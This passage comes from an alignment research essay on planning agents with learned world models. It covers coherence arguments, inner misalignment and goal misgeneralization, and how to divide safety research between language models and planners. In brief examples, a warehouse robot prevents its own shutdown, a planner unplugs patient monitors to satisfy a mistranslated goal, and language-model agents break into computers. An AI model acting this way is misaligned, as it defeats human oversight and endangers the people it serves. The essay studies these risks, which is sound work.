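An agent with gaps can lose money by swapping the egg and the dollar for the album, then swapping the album for the egg alone. It can avoid this by never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. After turning down the egg with the dollar, it would refuse the egg alone and keep the album. Thornley shows that if the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades, this rule protects it from every money pump for Completeness without making it act against its preferences. Gustafsson's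 money pumps for the other three axioms assume Completeness, so they don't work on such an agent either.

*Why Not Subagents?* replies that an agent with gaps in its preferences has a reason to close them. In its example, two people share a pizza and either can veto a change of topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John ranks anchovy last and David ranks it first. John therefore vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni. They could agree in advance that each will give up that veto with some probability. With the right probabilities, they get anchovy as often as before, and pepperoni replaces some of the mushroom. The agreement also gives the pair a complete set of preferences.

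This reply depends on the veto. An agent that follows Thornley's rule can accept anchovy in place of mushroom, and later pepperoni in place of anchovy, without filling any gap in its preferences. *Why Not Subagents?* also acknowledges that its traders think ahead when they sign the agreement but not when they trade. This difference would make sense if a designer set the preferences beforehand.

The philosopher Adam Bales questions whether advanced AI would avoid exploitation. Company boards vote by majority, which can produce circular preferences like the robot's, yet companies survive in highly competitive markets. Bales suggests that such exploitation is rarely a serious threat, or that the benefits of voting outweigh it. Perfectly consistent agents can still fall for fraud or give in to threats. Exact maximization also takes too much computation when an agent represents the world in fine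 detail. Bales concludes that developers' efforts to make AI capable will probably push it closer to maximizing expected utility, mainly in situations that it often meets or that others are likely to exploit. This seems the most defensible version of the coherence argument, but it is much weaker than what proponents of the classical theory wanted.

### What the designers settle

Shah made an exception that covers LeCun's design. He expected an agent that maximizes an explicitly represented utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because such a function has to be fairly simple. Tarsney assumes in his proofs about power that agents maximize expected utility. He calls this a substantive assumption because he doubts that the threat of exploitation would make agents behave this way. A planner that chooses the plan with the lowest average predicted cost meets the assumption by design.

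Within one round of planning, an agent that uses a world model and a cost function satisfies all four axioms. The cost module gives each predicted state a single number, so the agent can compare any two plans, and if two plans are tied, lowering the cost of one by any amount breaks the tie. The agent therefore has no preferential gaps. Thornley's shutdown proposal relies on those gaps, so it would need a different kind of cost. Engineers can read the intrinsic cost, so they don't have to infer a utility function from the agent's behavior.

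Two features that designers might add for safety violate the axioms. A planner that minimizes the worst-case cost prefers a sure cost of 1 to a sure cost of 2. If each option also carries a 50% chance of a cost of 10, the worst case is 10 either way and the planner is indifferent, which violates Independence. A hard constraint that allows no chance of a violation conflicts with Continuity. Under such a constraint, the hospital cart would take a slow route with no chance of hitting a visitor over a fast one with any chance. Bales points out that nobody has a money pump for Continuity. The closest argument shows only that such an agent will pay a fixed price to avoid an arbitrarily small risk, which may be what the designers of a hospital cart want.

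Over many rounds, the agent's behavior may not fit any fixed objective. A planner that samples plans at random can make different choices from the same starting state. The amortized actor repeats actions that had low costs in training, even if the cost has changed since. If the configurator switches a kitchen robot between cooking and tidying every minute, the robot keeps taking a pan out and putting it away. Each plan is the best one under the current weights, but the robot wastes energy, like the robot that circles through the garage. Bales makes a similar point about democracies, whose preferences can change with each new government.

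### A planner that changes its mind

Replanning can be wasteful even when the cost function stays fixed and every prediction is right. In a hypothetical example, a planner looks ahead two steps and counts prizes as negative costs. At time 0, it can spend 1 for access to a prize of 4 at time 2. It finds no other prize in that range, so it spends the 1, expecting a net gain of 3. At time 1, it can look ahead to time 3, where it finds a prize of 10. It can't have both prizes, so it gives up the first and takes the second, for a net gain of 9. If it had looked one step further at time 0, it would not have spent the 1 and would have gained 10.

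Thornley notes that when an agent loses out because it didn't foresee its options, the fault may lie in its knowledge or reasoning rather than its preferences. On that view, this planner has one objective, the total of all gains and losses, and pursues it badly, but the planner never calculates that total. At time 0, it maximizes the sum over times 0 to 2, and at time 1, the sum over times 1 to 3. Judged by the sum over times 0 to 2, changing the plan was a mistake, because it turned a gain of 3 into a loss of 1.

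Following Shah, we could still write a utility function that fits this behavior, such as one that rewards paying at time 0, but it would predict the planner's behavior poorly in other situations. If the prize of 10 came one step earlier, for example, the planner wouldn't pay, because its lookahead at time 0 would reach the prize.

Chess programs also plan to a moving horizon. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, warned that this can produce agents that change their minds. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, give an extreme case in which an agent can collect a single reward, worth 1/2 if it acts now, 2/3 if it waits one step, 3/4 if it waits two, and so on. An agent that counts only the present step and the next always prefers to wait one more step, so it never collects anything. An agent that values rewards 10% less for each step of delay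 waits twice and collects 3/4. Lattimore and Hutter add that serious cases seem rare in game-playing programs, presumably because few games reward delay in this way.

They also prove that an agent keeps to its plans in every environment exactly when the relative weight it gives any two future times never changes. A robot that plans to the end of its shift meets this condition, because that end is fixed. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) gives its agents a fixed lifetime for this reason, and attributes the inconsistency of agents with a moving horizon to their wrongly anticipating their own actions. If the weights depend only on how far away a reward is, they must shrink by the same factor with every step to meet the condition.

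Cutting off such a series of weights does little harm if the cutoff is distant enough. With weights that shrink by 10% per step, a planner that counts three steps ignores 73% of the total weight, while one that counts 50 steps ignores about 0.5%. A good critic also reduces the harm. In the example with two prizes, the planner keeps its 1 if the critic estimates at time 0 that waiting will bring more than 3 after time 2. So an objective-driven agent comes closer to maximizing a single objective as its horizon lengthens or its critic improves, and Byrnes worries most about long-horizon agents.

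A planner with a short horizon may abandon a plan that takes years, but this inconsistency over time does not protect against harmful plans that fit within the horizon. The warehouse robot that prevented its own shutdown needed to plan only five steps ahead.

### Whether an agent would repair its own inconsistencies

Coherence arguments can still help predict when an objective-driven agent would remove its own wasteful inconsistencies, as Omohundro expected. The agent has to foresee the loss and judge the repair worthwhile under its current cost function. The planner with the two prizes fails the first condition because it can't see the larger prize at time 0, and by time 1 it has already incurred the loss.

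Foresight could also lead the planner to make itself consistent in a way that leaves it worse off. Suppose it knew at time 0 that it would change its mind, but still counted only gains up to time 2. It would then give up as much as 3 more to lock itself into taking the prize of 4.

| Planner | Pays at time 0? | Prize taken | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees three steps and replans | Yes | 10 | 9 |
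| Sees three steps and locks in its first plan | Yes | 4 | 3, minus the cost of the lock |
| Sees three steps and has an accurate critic | No | 10 | 10 |
| Sees four steps | No | 10 | 10 |

Lattimore and Hutter suggest that an agent that knows it is inconsistent could treat its later selves as other players in a game. In the waiting problem, the first self can wait and leave the second to collect 2/3. The second collects because it expects the third to wait as well, which would put the reward beyond its planning horizon. But the same reasoning also supports collecting 1/2 at once, and in other problems it may not be clear which solution the agent should choose.

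*Time consistency and moving horizons for risk measures* (2009) explains why foresight of this kind tends to lengthen the horizon. To predict tomorrow's choice, an agent has to consider tomorrow's horizon, which lies a day beyond today's, so it might as well plan to that horizon now. The same argument applies to each later day, which extends the horizon into the distant future. If engineers gave a planner an accurate model of its own later planning, and it valued the outcomes it foresaw, it would become much more like the long-range maximizer of the classical theory.

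Even a farsighted agent may object to a change that would make its preferences consistent. The robot with circular preferences would become consistent if it started to prefer the kitchen to the garage. But it would then use battery power to go from the garage to the kitchen, even though it now prefers the garage. Bales makes this point about an AI that designs its successor.

A planner that looks only a few steps ahead may also reject a repair that would help it in the long run. Suppose it wastes 1 unit in the same way every day, and permanently lengthening its horizon would use 20 units. The repair would take 20 days to make up for that, so the planner would never choose it. Its engineers would see the waste in their test results and could lengthen the horizon or retrain the critic. For present planners, then, the pressure toward coherence will come mostly from people trying to raise success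 rates. They will probably fix the inconsistencies that show up in tests and leave the others.

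## Whether the learned parts can acquire aims of their own

Engineers write an objective-driven agent's intrinsic cost, but training produces its actor, critic and world model. Any of these trained parts can steer the agent toward outcomes the engineers did not specify, even when the intrinsic cost is correct.

### Inner misalignment

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues gave the standard account of this problem in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible plans or outputs for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Training is an optimizer, since it searches for network weights that do well on a training objective. The network it finds may produce outputs without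 searching, or it may be an optimizer too, which they call a *mesa-optimizer*. Training selects networks by their outputs, so a mesa-optimizer's objective can differ from the training objective as long as both lead to the same behavior in training.

In their example, an agent learns to reach the door in mazes where every door is red. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, it might go to a door or to a red object, and either would be consistent with its training. Sometimes training can't separate two objectives even though the data distinguish them. Suppose pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the agent earns its reward when the lamp lights up. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp rather than the button press. But an agent that maximizes button presses behaves exactly like one that maximizes light, so training doesn't favor either.

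LeCun's design resembles a remedy that Hubinger and colleagues suggest. If engineers program a strong search themselves, learning another one inside a network improves performance less. If a component learns only to predict cost, training favors accurate predictions, even where a wrong prediction would happen to produce good behavior. Hubinger and colleagues add that this doesn't determine what the component will predict in situations unlike its training data.

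Experiments usually test for *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation. Researchers can test for this without knowing whether the network searches internally. Langosco and colleagues (2022), who ran the CoinRun experiment with the moved coin, distinguished goal misgeneralization from a failure of capability, such as falling into a pit. An agent that runs skillfully past the coin is still capable but has the wrong goal.

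*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) links the problem to training for the highest average reward. Suppose the cheese is in the corner of 99% of training mazes. An agent that always runs to the corner already gets 99% of the possible reward, so fixing its goal would barely raise the average. *Regret* is the gap between what an agent earns in a maze and the most it could earn there. This agent's regret is as high as possible in every maze with the cheese elsewhere, so training that minimizes the highest regret in any maze would reject it. In grid worlds, the usual method of randomizing the levels produced goal misgeneralization, and methods based on regret were more robust, though they didn't always find the best policy. These methods still need some training mazes where running to the corner doesn't reach the cheese.

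### How the actor learns

MuZero's actor learns from its planner. For each position, a tree search simulates many sequences of moves, and the actor learns to predict how often the search tried each first move. *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) instead trains the actor to pick actions that the critic rates highly, with a bonus for variety. The actor then supplies some of the plans the planner compares.

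Agents in the Dreamer series don't plan when they act. Their actors practice inside the world model beforehand. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, describe how this works in Dreamer 4, which plays the video game Minecraft:

1. A world model learns to predict what happens next from recordings of the game.
2. The actor learns to imitate the recorded players, and another network learns to predict the reward for each task.
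3. Starting from recorded situations, the actor plays on inside the world model. The reward network scores the imagined results, and a critic estimates later rewards. Training makes actions more likely if they did better than the critic expected, and less likely if they did worse. A penalty keeps the actor close to a frozen copy of the imitator.

Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft without practicing in the game. Obtaining them takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

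In each of these systems, the cost or reward affects the actor only through training. Suppose the warehouse robot is trained to carry red boxes, and during training the red boxes are always on the left shelf and the blue ones on the right. The actor might learn to fetch red boxes or to go to the left shelf.

| Situation | Planner | Actor that learned "red boxes" | Actor that learned "left shelf" |
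|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | Left | Left | Left |
| Cost now asks for blue boxes | Right | Left | Left |
| Staff swap the red and blue boxes | Right | Right | Left |

Both actors need retraining when the cost changes, but only the second fails when the boxes move, a failure called goal misgeneralization.

Engineers can reduce the first problem by giving the actor an input that identifies the current task. In TD-MPC2, this input is a task embedding, a list of numbers that every component receives. It lets the actor switch between tasks it was trained on. For a new task, engineers can start with the embedding of a similar task and train further. A guardrail added after training poses the same difficulty as a new task, because the actor was never trained with it.

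An amortized actor is used to save time. Hubinger and colleagues expected pressure for speed to make a slow internal search less likely, but also to favor proxies that are quick to compute, such as "left shelf".

### A critic trained under an old cost

A critic that predicts costs incorrectly can make the built-in planner pursue the wrong goal. If the critic was trained only on mazes with red doors, it may predict low costs near anything red. A planner that looks a few steps ahead will then plan competently to reach red objects, much as a mesa-optimizer with that goal would. In this design, though, engineers know to inspect the critic.

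Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, tested how well agents adapt when a reward changes in one place. The agent first learned in a world with two exits, worth 4 and 2. The researchers then cut the first exit's reward to 1 and let the agent practice only in a zone around that exit, which it could leave only by taking the exit. An agent that made full use of its world model would then head for the second exit from almost anywhere outside that zone. PlaNet and DreamerV2, two agents with learned world models, adapted poorly, and earlier work had found the same for MuZero.

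Simple planners in a grid world showed two causes. One planner updated its value estimates only for the square it was on, so practice in the zone left the estimates everywhere else unchanged. Another used a world model to predict two steps ahead, assuming the agent would keep behaving as before. Both ended up mostly moving back and forth and earning nothing. A method with no world model did better because it kept going to the first exit and collecting a reward of 1. A planner that updated its estimates for squares all over the grid adapted fully.

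A longer horizon can make up for an outdated critic only if it reaches far enough. Suppose the planner looks five steps ahead and the one-way passage into the zone is eight steps from the first exit. At the passage, every plan that goes in ends inside the zone, where the outdated critic still predicts a reward near 4, so the agent goes in. Three steps later, the planner predicts the true reward of 1, but the agent can't turn back.

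*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) found that deleting old records from the area where new ones come in let PlaNet and DreamerV2 adapt to the change and come close to the best possible performance. They had struggled partly because their learned reward models mixed old and new rewards. LeCun's hard-wired intrinsic cost avoids that problem, but his critic could still be out of date. Even if engineers rescored the stored episodes with the new cost, the episodes would still show an agent pursuing the old task, so the critic would learn little about how well the agent could do at the new one.

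Critics can also be badly wrong when the reward never changes. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, compared the TD-MPC2 critic's estimates with the reward the actor would actually get. The critic tended to overestimate, and its error was 15% on a simple hopping task, 231% on a trotting dog and 2,159% on a running humanoid. They attribute this to how the agent gathers data. Because the planner chooses the actions, the agent rarely visits the poor states that the actor would have led it into, so the critic's mistakes about those states go uncorrected.

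They also prove that planning H steps ahead reduces an agent's reliance on the critic to at most γᴴ⁻¹ times that of an agent that takes the action the critic rates highest. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, this bound is 0.98 for three steps and 0.37 for 100, so the result guarantees almost no reduction when the horizon is short.

Planning during training has benefits too. *Dream-MPC* (2026) had TD-MPC2 critics evaluate a much better policy on a running task. A critic trained without planning gave nearly the same low value to every episode. One trained with planning made much smaller errors, because the planner had tried many random actions that the actor would not have.

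Errors like these mostly make an agent clumsy. An error acts like an aim when it biases the agent's choices in the same direction across many situations, as with a critic that rates everything red too favorably.

### What a world model might contain

A hospital cart's world model has to predict nurses and visitors, who make their own plans. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that predicting people might require a process like human judgment, "complete with internal motives for making one decision over another". A network that can represent planning might then use that ability to make its own plans.

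This is conjecture. Hubinger and colleagues gave theoretical reasons rather than examples, and thought that producing a mesa-optimizer in 2019 systems would require an artificial setup. A world model can also represent a nurse's aims without sharing them, as janus argued about simulated characters. To pursue an aim of its own, the world model would have to distort its predictions to influence the planner, but training on recorded outcomes penalizes inaccurate predictions.

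Commenters on *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence* disagreed about how likely the learned parts are to acquire aims of their own, though none offered evidence. One argued that the agent already contains an optimizer, so training is unlikely to produce another. A second replied that every module has to optimize something to do its job. A third was moderately optimistic that engineers could tailor a world model so narrowly to prediction that it would remain only a world model.

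It is easier to see how a world model could become biased toward predicting that the agent's task will succeed. Suppose the model learns from Minecraft recordings and also receives each player's task. Players who are looking for diamonds often find them, so the model might learn to predict diamonds from the task alone, whatever the player does. A planner using this model would have no reason to dig. Hafner and colleagues guard against this in Dreamer 4 by hiding the task from the part of the network that predicts the future. TD-MPC2's world model does receive the task embedding, but whether this makes its predictions too optimistic is also conjecture.

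MuZero's world model has a different weakness. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the model learns to predict rewards, values and improved policies instead of reconstructing what the agent observes. If color never affected the reward in training, the model's latent states may not record color, and no planner could then use them to sort boxes by color. A JEPA that learns from video without a task is less likely to have this problem.

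### Planning in networks that have no planner

Better evidence that an actor can learn to plan comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced DRC, a network that plays the game well. It has no world model or programmed search and learns only by reinforcement learning. Its layers can run several times before each move.

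In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside the network. They trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, to predict from the network's activity whether a box would later leave a given square, and in which direction. The predicted directions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends, and the network replaced some of them when they turned out to be blocked. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving.

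To test whether these routes guided the agent, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long route to the same goal. They then changed the network's activity to represent the long route as the plan. Depending on which layer they changed, the agent walked the long route in 90% to 99% of trials and pushed a box along the long route in 56% to 81%. Random changes of similar size worked, on average, at most about a third of the time.

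Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with more than 90% accuracy. The agent sometimes walked in circles before an irreversible move, and its plan changed 60% faster while it did, which suggests that circling gave the network time to plan. But the researchers found no sign that it compared the values of several complete plans, and concluded with low confidence that it did not search in that sense.

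In a follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced the process in the network's weights. Some units represent a move in a particular direction from a particular square. The weights between them extend a route one square at a time. When a route hits an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases its last few steps. When two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. Making the extending weights 1.4 times as strong let a network trained on 10 × 10 boards solve a 40 × 40 level.

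The follow-up concludes that mesa-optimizers now exist and that this network is one, with internal values that differ from its training reward. The reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, but the strength of a route in the network doesn't depend on its length. The network tends to choose short routes only because they usually connect first, and the researchers exploited this to make it choose the longer of two routes. The difference is harmless. It is debatable whether route strengths count as an explicit objective under the 2019 definition, but the network does build and select plans without having been programmed to.

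So if engineers let an amortized actor work without the planner, they may not have replaced search with habits. The actor may run its own search, guided by values that appear nowhere in the cost module. Hubinger and colleagues give a toy model of when training would favor this. Training picks the amount of internal search x that maximizes

(P − f(x)) / N + x

Here P is the total effort available for training, N is the number of situations that need different solutions, and f(x) is the effort it takes to build a search of strength x. If f(x) is 50x, each unit of internal search adds 1 unit in every situation but leaves 50/N less for the habits used there, so search gives a net gain when N is above 50. An actor that drives one warehouse route could manage with habits, while one for a household robot might do better by planning.

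The Sokoban results may not extend that far. Bush and colleagues also found planning in a different kind of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment. They also knew in advance what a Sokoban plan would look like, which made the planning much easier to find.

### When the planner corrects the actor

One safeguard is to run the planner before every action, so that the agent chooses each action using its current cost function. How well this works depends partly on where the candidate plans come from. Suppose the warehouse robot's task has switched to blue boxes, but its actor proposes only trips to the red ones. Even if the planner compares 500 plans using an accurate world model and cost function, all of them lead to red boxes.

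| Source of the 500 plans | Chance of finding a blue box if 1 random plan in 100 reaches one | If 1 in 10,000 does |
|---|---|---|
| All from the actor | 0% | 0% |
| 25 from the actor, 475 random | 99% | 5% |
| All random | 99% | 5% |

A few bad proposals do no harm, because the planner can reject them. But engineers use an actor mainly for tasks where random plans rarely succeed, and on those tasks the planner can do little without good proposals.

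TD-MPC2 mixes the actor's proposals with random ones, as its predecessor did in *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2022). The actor also influences the planner through the critic, which estimates the reward the actor would collect if it took over at the horizon. If the actor would turn back from the blue boxes, the critic gives a low value to a plan that stops just short of them. The planner may then reject the right plan even after finding it.

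MuZero's search favors moves that the actor considers likely. It next tries the move with the highest value of

Q + c × p × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the move's estimated value, p is the probability the actor gives it, N is the number of simulations so far, n is the number that tried this move, and c starts at 1.25 and slowly grows. Suppose the actor's favorite move has an estimated value of 0.5 and an untried alternative starts at 0. If the actor gives the alternative a probability of 10%, the search tries it after about 30 simulations. At 0.1%, it takes about 44,000.

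Engineers could remove the actor's influence on the search, but He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) found in *What model does MuZero learn?* that this can make the search fail. They trained MuZero on three games, then had it search without the actor's preferences and with random continuations in place of the critic. With the learned world model, this search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout and only partly worked in Cart Pole. The world model was least accurate for actions the agent rarely took, so the actor had been keeping the search where its predictions were reliable.

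When He and colleagues restored the actor's preferences, planning improved on the actor alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander but not in Breakout. Planning with a perfect model improved on the actor by much more. A planner can therefore correct small mistakes near the actor's usual behavior more reliably than it can correct a wrong goal, which requires evaluating actions the agent has seldom taken.

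A separate check on the actor's proposals can help. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses an estimator to reject targets that agents propose for themselves but can't reach. But the check needs to be independent of the actor. If an actor was trained inside a world model that wrongly predicts success for some shortcut, it may have learned to take that shortcut, and a planner that uses the same world model will accept it.

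None of this applies when the actor works alone, as it does in Dreamer 4. Engineers could still run a planner on one decision in 100 and compare its choice with the actor's. After the cost function changes, they would soon notice that the actor was outdated. But if the actor has a wrong goal that affects only one decision in 10,000, it would make about 100 mistakes, on average, before the planner checked one.

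## How to divide alignment research between language models and planning agents

The agents that cause problems today run on language models, while planners with learned world models are still mostly laboratory systems. How much research on planners is worth doing now depends on how likely they are to replace language models, how soon, and whether work done before then would still apply.

### What AMI Labs and its rivals have released

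LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to found AMI Labs. AMI Labs' *Official launch* (2026) announced in March that the company had raised $1.03 billion from investors including Nvidia, Toyota Ventures and Samsung. The company names robotics, industrial control, healthcare and wearable devices as target uses, and it promises open publications and open-source code.

AMI has so far released research but no products. In August 2026, FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs* found only theory papers from AMI, with no trained models. In October, Zhang and colleagues, who all list AMI as an affiliation, released H-JEPA with code and trained models. RoboJEPA, which French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) also credits to AMI, comes from Meta's research lab, which published the code and every trained model. One of RoboJEPA's senior authors, Mahmoud Assran, has joined AMI.

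Outsiders will probably see less of AMI's commercial work. AMI has an exclusive deal with the healthcare company Nabla, which FutureSearch doesn't expect to lead to a public release. AMI's best-known rival is World Labs, a startup from the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. World Labs (2026) announced in September that it would join the chipmaker AMD. Its *Atlas* (2026) introduces a model that generates and simulates 3D scenes, but people have to request access.

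### World models without planners

Many companies that advertise world models are not building objective-driven agents, and some are not building world models either. *世界是个什么模型？* (张, 2026) reports that about 100 companies in China say they work on world models. One investor there thinks at most five startups train one from scratch. Other companies have relabeled simulation software or video generators as world models.

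Even serious robotics work mostly uses world models in other ways. *世界模型变天了*, a November 2026 survey from the Chinese news site 钛媒体, describes several systems. Nvidia's GR00T 2 predicts future images and robot actions together. G0.7, from the Chinese company Galaxea, predicts video only during training, then outputs each action directly in 60 milliseconds. Tesla uses its world model to test and train the networks that drive its cars. As the survey describes them, none of these systems compares plans by predicted cost while operating. Speed is one likely reason, since V-JEPA 2's planner needed 16 seconds for each action.

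World models could therefore become standard in robotics without a shift to objective-driven agents. The robots would then resemble LeCun's amortized actor working alone, and the main worry would be that they had learned the wrong goals in training.

Language models are also moving into robotics. In a simulated test with two-armed robots, Anthropic's general-purpose model Fable 5.2 succeeded 64.9% of the time, up from 27.6% for the previous version. According to 钛媒体, Anthropic says this beats most systems built specifically for robot control. Four days after Fable 5.2's release, OpenAI confirmed it had merged its separate robotics team into its core research group.

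### Language models that set goals for a planner

Planning agents may be more likely to be combined with language models than to replace them. In Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5, a reasoning model tracks the task and the surroundings, while an action model moves the arm and hand. A humanoid robot running it has sorted metal brackets at Mercedes-Benz plants in Germany and Hungary with 96% success, though Google hasn't published the number of trials or the speed of the line.

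The lower model there isn't a planner, but engineers could replace it with one. The language model would then do much of the configurator's job, which LeCun found hard to specify. AMI's chief executive, Alex LeBrun, calls world models complementary to language models, so this design would suit his company too.

A hybrid can fail even when both parts work as intended. Suppose a nurse asks for a quiet ward at night, and the language model turns this into the goal "no alarm sounding after 10 p.m." The planner finds that unplugging the patient monitors minimizes its cost function. The goal looks sensible to someone reading the language model's text, and a check of the planner shows that it met the goal. Neither check covers the translation of the request into a cost, where the mistake occurred.

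### How soon a shift could come

In Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), LeCun says that within five years researchers might at best be convinced they are "on a good path" to human-level AI. Fortune (2025) reports his earlier estimate that world-model systems may take about a decade to mature. 张 compares the field to GPT models in 2018 and 2019, and puts commercial use five to ten years away.

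FutureSearch gives a median date of May 2028 for AMI's first public product, model or API, with an 80% interval from March 2027 to January 2031. The H-JEPA release might already count on a loose reading, but those are small research models. FutureSearch also gives a 15% chance that a world model will beat leading language models on a recognized benchmark before 2028. The chance of a shift away from language models is a separate question, because a world model could win on video prediction and change little else, and a shift could also come well after 2028.

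The best evidence for faster progress is *RoboJEPA*, which compares world models with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters. Only those trained with more than 10²² arithmetic operations could solve simulated object-handling tasks that required planning beyond the next best move. Developers use far more than that to train leading language models, so computing power wouldn't stop someone from training a much larger world model, though a shortage of data might. 钛媒体 puts existing useful robot data at around a million hours, while leading companies think they need about 100 million.

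On this evidence, planners look unlikely to replace language models completely before 2030. Hybrids, or planners that lead only in physical tasks, seem much more plausible.

### The case for starting early

Byrnes makes the strongest case for hedging. If language models behave decently largely because they imitate people, as he argues, methods that work by shaping this imitation may fail on a planner. For this reason, he has spent years studying human social drives instead of current chatbots. Vendrov's 2022 essay on LeCun's architecture was a similar hedge.

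The area also seems neglected. The shutdown experiments that Thorstad reviews, for example, leave out planners with learned world models.

Theory takes a long time, too. Soares and colleagues stated the shutdown problem in 2015, and Carey and Everitt published conditions under which indifference keeps a person in control eight years later. Byrnes published his critique of LeCun's cost function in 2023 and still expects his current plan to fail. If planners became dominant in 2032, researchers who started only then might have to rely on whatever theory already existed.

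### The case for working on present systems

Language-model agents have already broken into other people's computers, so research on them can prevent harm now. LeCun blames insecure sandboxes for such incidents, and he told Forlini that many AI labs lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. An OpenAI safety researcher had named the same weakness earlier that week as a main reason AI may do great harm. If they are right, some of the most urgent work is ordinary security engineering. That work would also apply to planning agents, because a sandbox has to contain any kind of agent that runs in it.

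LeCun has suggested that AMI may have no product for about five years, and the forecaster FutureSearch expects language models to have transformed society by then. If so, mistakes with language models could matter more than anything researchers learn about planners today. Later AI systems might also do much of the planner research quickly, though people would have to be able to trust the results.

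LeCun's remark to TIME that superintelligent AI has no good design yet is also a reason to doubt early work on its safety. Planner designs are still changing from month to month. In October 2026, *Learning Goal-Conditioned Subgoals through Frozen Hierarchical World Models* (2026) replaced the upper-level search in a two-level planner distributed with H-JEPA with a small trained network that supplies what the upper-level world model needs. The lower level still searches. Anyone who had spent the year studying how the upper-level search exploits errors would have to study what the network had learned instead.

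The classical theory was early work on a kind of AI that was not the first to be built. But much of it, including the analysis of shutdown and goal change, was abstract enough to apply to LeCun's design a decade later. This suggests that early alignment research should depend as little as possible on the details of one architecture.

### Which research carries over

The areas below run roughly from the most transferable to the least.

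| Research | What carries over to planners | What probably doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Designing costs | Methods for collecting and combining people's judgments | Evidence that a learned score is good enough, if no planner has searched against it |
| Shutdown and goal change | Theorems about agents in general | Experiments that vary the wording of an instruction |
| Interpreting latent states | Tools for reading facts from a network's activity | Catalogs of what particular parts of a language model do |
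| Testing planners for exploitation | Tests on language models that write many answers and keep the best | Tests tied to one search method or world model |
| Oversight through readable text | Monitoring of the language model in a hybrid | Most of the rest |

Developers of language models already train networks to predict which answers people prefer. A planner could use such a network as a cost term, but it would search for states with a low predicted cost at every decision, which is a harder test of the network than using it only in training. Researchers could measure the difference now by using an existing preference model to pick the best plan or answer from increasingly large sets.

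Zhang and colleagues show how an interpretability method used on language models can transfer to planning agents. They trained small networks to recover facts from H-JEPA's latent states. In one environment, a second object drifted smoothly but sometimes jumped to a random place. Training encourages each level to drop information it can't predict, and the object's position was harder to recover at higher levels.

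If the upper level of a hospital cart's planner leaves out visitors because they move unpredictably, a guardrail at that level can't protect them, and engineers would have to enforce it at a lower level. But engineers couldn't assume that the upper level leaves out such details, because the higher levels dropped little information on the block-moving tasks.

Oversight that depends on readable text transfers worst from language models to planning agents. Investigators learned much about the Hugging Face break-in from what the agents had written, but a planner's record is a list of latent states and costs. LawZero's proposed veto has a similar limitation because its Predictor evaluates statements, so someone would first have to describe the planner's intended result in words.

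### A worked allocation

A simple model shows how these considerations combine. Suppose some research applies only to language models and some only to planners. Let p be the chance that planners become the most capable agents, and x the share of effort that goes to planners. The model assumes that:

- without a shift, planner research is worth nothing and language-model research has a weight of 1;
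- with a shift, language-model research keeps half its weight, because people will have used those agents in the meantime, and planner research done beforehand has a weight of v;
- each doubling of the effort in an area adds the same amount of value, so returns diminish.

The expected value is then, up to a constant,

(1 − p/2) × ln(1 − x) + p × v × ln(x)

and it is highest when

x = pv / (1 − p/2 + pv)

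If v is 0.5, much of the early work targeted the wrong design. If v is 2, early work is especially valuable because theory takes so long to develop that people who start late can't catch up. The last column of the table uses square roots instead of logarithms, which makes returns diminish more slowly, so four times the effort gives twice the value.

| Chance of a shift | Best share, v = 0.5 | Best share, v = 1 | Best share, v = 2 | v = 1, square roots |
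|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | 5% | 9% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 5% | 10% | 17% | 1% |
| 20% | 10% | 18% | 31% | 5% |
| 40% | 20% | 33% | 50% | 20% |

All of these inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured v or how quickly returns diminish. The last column shows that the results in the other columns depend on the assumed form of diminishing returns. If returns are logarithmic, the first bit of effort in an empty area is very valuable, so some hedging is always optimal in the model. With square-root returns, a 5% chance of a shift justifies almost no hedging.

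The shares in the table apply only to research that is useful for just one kind of agent. If 40 of 100 researchers work on problems common to both, such as containment or general theory, the shares apply to the other 60. With a 20% chance of a shift and v = 1, about 11 of those 60 would work on planners.

Within planner research, it makes sense to start early on a theorem about when an agent accepts a new goal, because it may take years to prove and still apply after several changes of architecture. Tests of a particular planner can wait until the design settles, unless they are easy to run. Some already are, because anyone can download the RoboJEPA and H-JEPA models and check how often a stronger search finds plans that only look good.

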